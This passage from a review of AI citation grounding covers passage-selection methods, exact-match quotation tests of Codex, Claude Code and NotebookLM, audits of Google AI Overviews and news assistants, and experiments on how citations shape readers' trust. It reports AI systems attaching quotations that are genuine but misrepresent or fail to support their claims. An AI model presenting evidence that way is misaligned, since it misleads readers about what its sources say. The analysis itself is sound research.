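Some systems choose supporting passages after the answer is written. They split the answer into claims and the document into sentences or paragraphs, score each passage by how similar it is to a claim, and show the one with the highest score. The table uses a simple score, Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. The sentence on page 4 has sixteen distinct words, including all ten in the claim, so its score is 10/16, or 0.63.

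The search therefore returns the forecast. A hurried reader sees the same words and the same number as in the claim, and may miss that the sentence only describes what the company expected. The sentence that refutes the claim ranks last because the only word it shares with the claim is "meters". The search looks for wording similar to the claim's, so when the claim is wrong, it favours the passage worded most like the mistake.

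Many systems compare words and also numerical representations of meaning, so that "fall" can match "cut". Comparing meaning would probably raise the score of page 31, but the forecast would still be a very close match. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that used both kinds of comparison, and warns that the highest-scoring passage is not necessarily the most faithful evidence.

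### Marking the span while writing

A model can also read the documents first and cite them as it writes. After each claim, it names the supporting document and copies the supporting words, known as a span. It may misquote if the only safeguard is a prompt instruction to copy exactly. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and while it is quoting, software blocks any token that would depart from the document's text.

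In the Aldmoor case, the model might write its claim, mark "Household use fell by 18% between 2021 and 2023", and stop. The quotation is genuine and the figure matches, but the constraint doesn't require the model to continue to the hosepipe ban. The model also writes the claim before it quotes, so it can only choose words to fit what it has already written.

The marked passage also may not be the source of the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation could be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

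### Extracting quotations first

In the third method, the model first copies the relevant sentences and then writes the answer from those quotations alone. This should produce fewer unsupported claims because the model selects the evidence before writing, and Worledge and colleagues found that it did in their tests.

The method can still go wrong at either step. Suppose the model extracts "Household use fell by 18%" and "the company fitted smart meters". Both quotations are exact, but when the model joins them, it may imply that the meters caused the fall. It can't use the hosepipe ban or the figure on page 31 to correct this error, because it left them out when it extracted the quotations. A reader who sees the two quotations beside the claim has no sign that anything is missing.

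### What an exact-match test guarantees

Al Kalbani and colleagues used an exact-match test, which searches the cited document for the quoted words, to check quotations from three AI tools: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM (now Gemini Notebook). The tests probably took place in the summer of 2026. Each tool read the same 102 articles mentioning the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. For each article, the tool had to say whether the article dealt with the plume in substance or only in passing, and give a supporting quotation with its page number. A script then looked for each quotation on the stated page and, if it wasn't there, in the rest of the article, ignoring differences in spacing, hyphenation and line numbers.

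| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Quotations that matched word for word | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) | 66 | 34 | 65 |

Every quotation Codex gave was genuine, but it misjudged 66 of the 102 articles. It gave no quotation for only two articles, so at least 64 of the wrong judgements came with a genuine quotation. The researchers counted any departure from an earlier expert review as an error, although the line between a passing and a substantial mention is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, Codex's agreement with that review on the distinction was little better than chance.

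An exact match guarantees that the words are in the source, but they may still be unrepresentative of it, fail to imply the claim, or be hard for the reader to find. Of NotebookLM's 94 exact quotations, 52 were not on the page it gave.

The test also has to use the cited document. NotebookLM included two quotations in a longer synthesis of the articles. One had the wrong page number. The other was not in the cited article but appeared word for word in a referee's comment on its manuscript. The model wrote these quotations into its answers, so the results do not show the accuracy of the passages that Gemini Notebook displays when a reader hovers over a citation.

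Numbers cause the same difficulty. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), annotators traced the figures in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. They found 53 unsupported figures, of which 47 were in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric, run or statistic. Searching for the number alone would have made all 47 look supported. People can miss these errors too. When one annotator relabelled 20 of the claims without seeing the first labels, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards the verdict that the figure came from the wrong place.

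Some published tests of citation support check even less. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, uses a language model to judge whether each quotation supports its claim. If a reference has only a title, the model has to count it as supporting when the title suggests that the paper is probably relevant.

### The right document and the wrong sentence

A system can name the right document and still quote the wrong part of it. Yeginbergen and colleagues measured the two separately in a framework called FullCite, which requires a document's identifier and a word-for-word span after every claim. They tried three versions:

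- **Prompted:** the prompt asks for exact quotations, and nothing enforces this.
- **Constrained:** the software allows only text from the document, and the model starts again if it breaks the format.
- **Post-hoc:** the model writes the quotation freely, and software then replaces it with the most similar real text in the document that the model named.

The post-hoc version compares the document with the model's attempted quotation, not the claim, so it is closer to repairing a quotation than to the search described above. In one case, the model wrote "culturally responsive learning environments" where the source sentence has "responsible". Constrained decoding would have rejected the whole quotation at that word, but the post-hoc version found the real sentence.

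Yeginbergen and colleagues score the results with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of what the system cited that was correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that it cited):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Document F1 compares the cited documents with a list of the correct ones. Span F1 compares the wording of the quotations with the evidence that annotators marked. For example, if five documents are relevant and a system cites two of them and nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 40%, and its document F1 is 57 on a scale of 0 to 100.

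The figures below come from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with the documents and exact evidence recorded for each. FullCite used 678 of these questions, with five documents for each. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, both small enough for researchers to run themselves.

| Version | Qwen: document F1 | Qwen: span F1 | Gemma: document F1 | Gemma: span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
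| Prompted | 58.08 | 6.18 | 36.57 | 28.84 |
| Constrained | 43.37 | 17.35 | 38.91 | 20.76 |
| Post-hoc | 49.25 | 24.23 | 43.37 | 20.90 |

With Qwen, moving from the prompted to the post-hoc version made the quotations much better and the choice of documents somewhat worse. With Gemma, the same change had the opposite effects. Qwen's results alone are not enough to conclude that improving the quotations makes it harder to find the right document.

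The reason for the reversal is unclear. The post-hoc version rejects answers that break the format and returns no answer after several failed attempts, but this happened on only 3.5% of BioASQ questions, too few to explain changes of this size. Gemma's fall in span F1 was the exception, as the score rose in the other five combinations of the study's two models and three question sets. The largest gain was Qwen's, from 12.80 to 61.87 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions. But the post-hoc version returned no answer to about 42% of those questions, so part of the gain may come from dropping the hard ones.

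A span F1 of 24 does not mean that 24% of the quotations supported their claims, because a system loses points for choosing a supporting sentence that the annotators did not mark. Yeginbergen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the quotations supported the claims, and two of the researchers checked 50 examples. Support scores were high for all three versions. But the same model had written each claim and its quotation together, so a quotation could support its claim while both misrepresented the document. The Aldmoor claim and its trimmed quotation would score well on such a test.

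A document's position also affected how often it was cited. In the prompted version, 82% of the BioASQ citations went to the first two of the five documents. If the fifth contains evidence against a claim, a reader may well never see a quote from it. Larger commercial models may do better on all of this, but FullCite did not test any.

### Audits of products in use

Audits of products from 2025 and 2026 found a lower rate of unsupported claims than Worledge and colleagues found with Gemini in 2024, but the rate was still high enough to matter.

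For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Two people re-examined 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support.

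The share of unsupported claims could be higher for a reader who opens only the link beside each claim. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview supported it, and the typical Overview cited eight. But they left out pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which Google cites often, so some of the claims they counted as unsupported may have had support there.

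The audit also shows that Google already identifies passages for at least some of its links. The link addresses can include a "text fragment", which makes the browser jump to particular words on the page and highlight them. Xu and colleagues gave these fragments to the judging model as extra context but did not score them separately. A highlighted passage can't contain more support than its whole page, so a reader who saw only the highlighted passages would probably find no support for more than 7% of claims.

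The largest recent human audit covers news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and at least one significant problem in 45%. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* lists missing, wrong and misleading attributions among the sourcing problems, and reports that Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. A Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026).

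These rates look far worse than 11% partly because they count answers rather than claims, and one bad citation can be enough to make an answer fail. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, 78% of the Overviews would contain at least one (1 − 0.89¹³). The real share is probably lower, because unsupported claims are likely to cluster in the same Overviews.

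Medical answers show the same gap between counting whole responses and counting individual statements. Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Wu and others, in which 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, now an old model, about 30% of individual statements had no support. According to a personal blog, *AI citation benchmarks*, the study used 800 questions and about 58,000 statement-source pairs, and physicians agreed with the automatic judge about 89% of the time.

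*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results from earlier tests of AI research assistants. In one test of 100 PhD-level tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another test, drawn from requests people had made to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The two tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of whether the products improved.

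The experts who worked with Al Kalbani and colleagues graded whole syntheses without knowing which tool had written them. Their average ratings for accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 on a five-point scale. They also found errors that a check of quotations would miss. One synthesis described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles describe it the same way, so a supporting passage would be easy to find, but the paper that first described the plume has warm, dry air above a moist layer.

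### How far to trust the auditors

Auditors also find citations hard to check. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two AI judges assessed 4,649 real biomedical citations produced by three open models. One judge found that 15.9% of the cited papers did not support the claim, while the other put the figure at 10.6%. The first judge rated 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting the claim and 46.7% as partly supporting it. An audit limited to yes-or-no verdicts can therefore report very different error rates depending on whether it counts partial support as support.

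*GANDR* (2026) compared an automatic audit of legal answers with the judgement of two legally trained annotators on 148 assertions. The audit flagged 87.5% of the assertions that the annotators questioned, and about one in five of its warnings was false. It was less reliable at identifying what was wrong, so the paper treats that part of its output as advisory.

Human experts are not a fully reliable standard either. *DeepFact* (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly, even though their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The study deliberately chose important and risky claims, and most claims in everyday answers are easier. Still, a reader who spends half a minute with a supporting passage is unlikely to do better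 on claims like these.

### What a bad passage does to the reader

One AI Overview in the audit said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, though they named the festival's own site and StubHub. Seeing any of the lines naming those sites beside the claim would have shown the reader that something was wrong. With only links, the reader would have had to read every cited page to find this out.

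In another case, the Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon. The cited text contradicted this, explaining that the spacecraft would not go into lunar orbit and would loop around the Moon instead. If the display showed only the part about looping around the Moon, most readers would take it as support for the claim, but a reader who opened the article would see the denial just before it.

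A third Overview gave 10:30 p.m. Eastern Time as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues classed the claim as vaguely supported, partly because another source gave the show's usual length. A quotation from the first source that included the time but not the year would have appeared to support the claim exactly.

An irrelevant passage is therefore less dangerous than one that almost fits, and software that selects passages by their similarity to the claim tends to select ones that almost fit. As the software gets better at finding similar text, readers will see fewer obviously wrong passages. Such passages alert readers that a claim may be unsupported, so readers will lose some of these warnings unless the software also gets better at identifying passages that support the claim.

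Setting a minimum similarity score doesn't solve this. In the Aldmoor report, any cut-off low enough to admit the real figure on page 23 (0.27) also admits the forecast (0.63). A minimum score does help with claims like the one about AXS, provided the software displays a notice that it found no supporting passage, rather than just a link. For the harder cases, showing more text around the quotation would reveal the hosepipe ban and the denial about lunar orbit. To reach page 31, the software would also have to search for evidence against the claim, for example by looking for what happened in streets without meters. The prototype by Kambhamettu and colleagues already displays excerpts that contradict a claim.

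## Experiments on how citations affect trust and reliance

Readers who never open a citation may still trust an answer more because it has one, as one participant in the study by Venkit and colleagues admitted doing. If many people do this, citations increase overreliance on wrong answers. But citations reduce overreliance among readers who open the source and discover the error. Which effect is larger depends on how many readers open the source and what they find there.

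### Real and random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant to the answer. On 13 March 2024, each of 303 online participants asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own, and it answered each in at most three sentences. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

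GPT-4 wrote each answer without using the cited pages. Software then searched Google for relevant pages and attached the top result or the top five. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the software instead attached pages it had found for other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about income tax. The citations appeared as small numbers, and pointing at one showed only the page's address.

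Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points.

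The paper nevertheless reports that even random citations raised trust significantly. The figures don't support this, because ratings varied so much that a gap of 0.13 could well be due to chance. The analysis also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so even the result for relevant citations is less certain than it looks.

The higher trust may have been justified. Participants chose their own questions, and nobody recorded which answers were wrong. If GPT-4 was right nearly every time, an average trust rating of 8.1 may have matched its accuracy better than 7.7.

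### Trust as the absence of monitoring

Ding and colleagues take their idea of trust from the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone means monitoring them less. This idea leads to two predictions about citations. The first is that a citation should raise trust, even among readers who never check it, because it makes checking possible. The second is that people who check a citation should trust the answer less than people who don't. The second prediction also follows from the cost-benefit model.

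People hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%). Of those who saw one citation per answer, 25% hovered over a citation at least once in the session, compared with 58% of those who saw five. Readers who saw five had more citations to be curious about, but also more to hover over by accident. Ding and colleagues call all of these hovers checking, although a web address alone doesn't show whether the page supports the claim.

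As predicted, people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. But they gave the rating after they had read the answer and had the chance to look at its citations, so the order of events is unknown. They may have looked because they already doubted the answer, or begun to doubt it after seeing an odd or unimpressive address. It is also possible that people who knew something about the subject were both more curious about the source and harder to please.

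Ding and colleagues also compared people's ratings on the three questions before they checked a citation with their ratings on the three after. Ratings did not change significantly, even when the citation was random. Finding an irrelevant citation doesn't seem to have damaged people's general trust in the chatbot, though it may have lowered their rating of that one answer. To find out whether checking lowered that rating or people checked answers they already doubted, researchers would have to choose at random who sees the source, for instance by opening it automatically beside some answers.

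### Links beside right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did record which answers were wrong, in both of the studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

In June 2024, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants accepted nine of those wrong answers. They then tried the same questions again, with suggestions for follow-up prompts such as asking for sources. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. Their reasons for feeling more confident included seeing sources and getting the same answer again.

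Sources also helped some participants find errors. Over the two rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One participant discovered that ChatGPT had the wrong size for a Go board, which made its calculation wrong. However, participants still accepted a wrong answer in four of the 30 cases where they checked a source.

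Kim and colleagues' second study was a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults in August 2024. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers had prepared its answers with GPT-4o and taken its links from Perplexity. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links were plain web addresses with no preview. Participants could open them but were asked not to search the web themselves.

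The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how many questions people would get right if the assistant were right 50% of the time, as Theta was, or 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions right, assistant 50% right | Questions right, assistant 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
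| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

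Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by about six percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, as in the experiments on AI explanations described earlier. Links helped less when combined with explanations, as they usually are in real assistants. People who saw both still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

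The best choice also depends on how often the assistant is right. Links alone gave the best results with Theta, but if an assistant is right more than about 57% of the time, people would answer more questions correctly with both links and an explanation. They would also accept more of the errors the assistant still makes.

Links made people more confident when Theta was wrong, too. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale and lowered the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Much of that confidence was unjustified, because about two-thirds of the final answers in that condition were still wrong, though the average also includes people who had opened a link and rejected Theta's answer.

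### What opening the links added

When an answer had links, participants opened at least one 25.8% of the time. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. As in the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants varied widely, and whether the answer was right had no clear effect on whether they opened links. In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Kim and other colleagues tested how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect people who ask an AI search engine medical questions. Those participants also rarely clicked on its source links.

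In the 2024 experiment with Theta, the acceptance rates of people who opened links can be compared with those of people who left them closed:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

People judged answers better when they opened a link, but they still accepted 63% of the wrong ones. The linked pages were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues found them mostly accurate. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and one minute when they didn't, so they can't have read much of three web pages, and many may never have found the sentence they needed to check the answer.

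In the middle row, people who were shown links but didn't open them accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no links. This counts against the idea that links falsely reassure people who don't open them, but the comparison isn't a fair test because participants decided for themselves when to click. Someone who already thought Theta was wrong could reject the answer without opening a link, which would lower the figure in that row.

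People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They could see the contradictions without clicking, as they could a refuting passage shown beside a claim. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, the difference may be partly due to the particular questions.

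People may be more likely to check a source when the assistant expresses doubt. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study in which six people answered quiz questions with a customised version of ChatGPT. Participants clicked a "View Source" button 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After viewing the source, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

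Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Together with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that people who had not looked at the source accepted nearly every answer when the source was unrelated, but only about 62% when it matched. Those people could not tell unrelated sources from matching ones, so Sohn and colleagues provide little evidence either way.

### Source icons that nobody could open

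A more direct way to test whether sources reassure people is to show only the outward sign of a source, without its content. Warren and colleagues did something close to this in June 2025, in an experiment alongside their survey of AI users. They showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation on a phone, for at least 30 seconds. The researchers had prepared the conversations, which were about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions contained an error. For instance, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

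Some screenshots had source icons under the answer. Others showed the chatbot's confidence as a label, a percentage or a speech bubble, and others combined icons with a remark such as "Plant experts agree". A control version had none of these. Participants saw only screenshots, so they could not open the sources.

Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on a five-point scale and wrong answers at 3.63. Answers shown with source icons alone received the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but no display differed significantly from any other after Warren and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Icons produced more trust than a confidence percentage did, but not significantly more than no display. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the displays no longer made a difference.

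This result is compatible with the increase in trust that Ding and colleagues found if a citation nobody opens raises trust a little. Their increase of 0.39 points on a ten-point scale corresponds to only about 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Roughly 500 people saw the icons alone and about as many saw no indicator, and a comparison of groups that size could miss such a small effect.

People may respond differently when they have something at stake. Participants in this experiment had no decision to make, so they had little reason to be reassured or suspicious. They also knew the chatbot only from one conversation, whereas regular users of an assistant may have learned to take its links for granted.

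### Unearned reassurance or useful evidence

Most of the evidence that citations reassure people without good reason comes from what people say and how they rate answers. In the experiment with Theta, adding links to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised people's ratings of how well it was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 out of seven. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible. Another 29 said they had gone against Theta because an answer had no sources, so they were judging answers by whether links were present. The shift in opinion that He and Liu found among people with the sidebar also fits this view.

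In the experiment with Theta, links reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. Acceptance of wrong answers is better evidence about overreliance than a trust rating, because a person can call an answer well supported and still reject it. Trust can also rise slightly while people accept fewer wrong answers, if the few who open the links correct enough errors.

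But the links in that experiment were unusually helpful. Even when Theta was wrong, they mostly led to accurate pages on the subject, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. If a source contains the same mistake as the answer, as with the glue on pizza, opening it may make the reader more confident in the error. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

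Literature reviews don't settle the question, because they draw on the same few experiments. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, conclude that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers by making answers easier to verify, and that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They cite only the experiment with Theta for the effect of sources. Blanchard and colleagues classify only six of the 18 studies in their table as examining verification, though all 18 measured reliance in some way. They point out that researchers often infer from a change in reliance that people became more sceptical or checked more, without observing either.

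### Does a visible passage reassure more than a link?

A quotation looks more like proof than a citation number does, so it might reassure readers who don't read it properly. It is also easier to read than a linked source, so more people may notice when it doesn't support the claim. The experiments in this section can't separate these effects because none of them showed quotations. Ding and colleagues showed only numbers and web addresses, Kim and colleagues used bare links, and the screenshots had icons.

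*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) reports a study that did show people supporting passages. In September 2025, 21 crowd workers compared pairs of AI answers and said which they trusted more. The better answer in each pair drew on relevant passages. The weaker one drew on the model's training alone or on passages that covered only part of the subject. The workers then saw the same pair again with extra information. For some questions, this was a list of the better answer's supporting passages. For others, links also connected each statement to its passage. For a third set, the workers saw a note listing the aspects of the subject that an answer had left out.

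The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing this information and in 165 afterwards. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one 27 times out of 100 with linked statements, 23 times with a list of passages and 19 times with the note on missing aspects. These small differences are only weak evidence that connecting a passage to its claim makes it more useful, because the questions differed between the three sets and six workers made 60% of all the comparisons.

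The study can't show whether the passages themselves persuaded anyone. Where the better answer had passages, the weaker one carried a notice that it had no traceable origin or that its claims could not be reliably checked, so a worker could choose correctly from the notice alone. Łajewska and Balog also measured which answer people trusted, not whether they could find a mistake in it, so participants who had simply learned to prefer answers with sources would have looked just as sensible.

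The workers' comments suggest that evidence matters more for some questions than for others. One wrote that the numbers in one answer couldn't be verified because it had no citations, while the other answer's quoted sources looked authoritative. Another said that subjective questions need no sources. The first comment doesn't show whether the worker read the quotations or only noticed them.

Source names may account for part of this impression. In the fact-checking experiment with dropdown boxes, Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the names of the sources, so participants tried to judge how reliable each source was from the text alone. Omitting the name prevents a publisher's reputation from making a passage more credible, but it also removes a legitimate reason for readers to doubt it.

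Irons and colleagues compared passages with a whole document, but they left out people who hadn't opened the material, who are the people an unread citation might reassure.

To test whether quoted passages reassure people who don't read them, an experiment would need to show people wrong answers with a passage that plainly contradicts the claim, a passage on an unrelated subject, a bare link, or no citation. People who only notice that a passage is there should accept about as many wrong answers with either kind of passage, and more than they would with no citation. People who read the passage should accept far fewer when it contradicts the claim.
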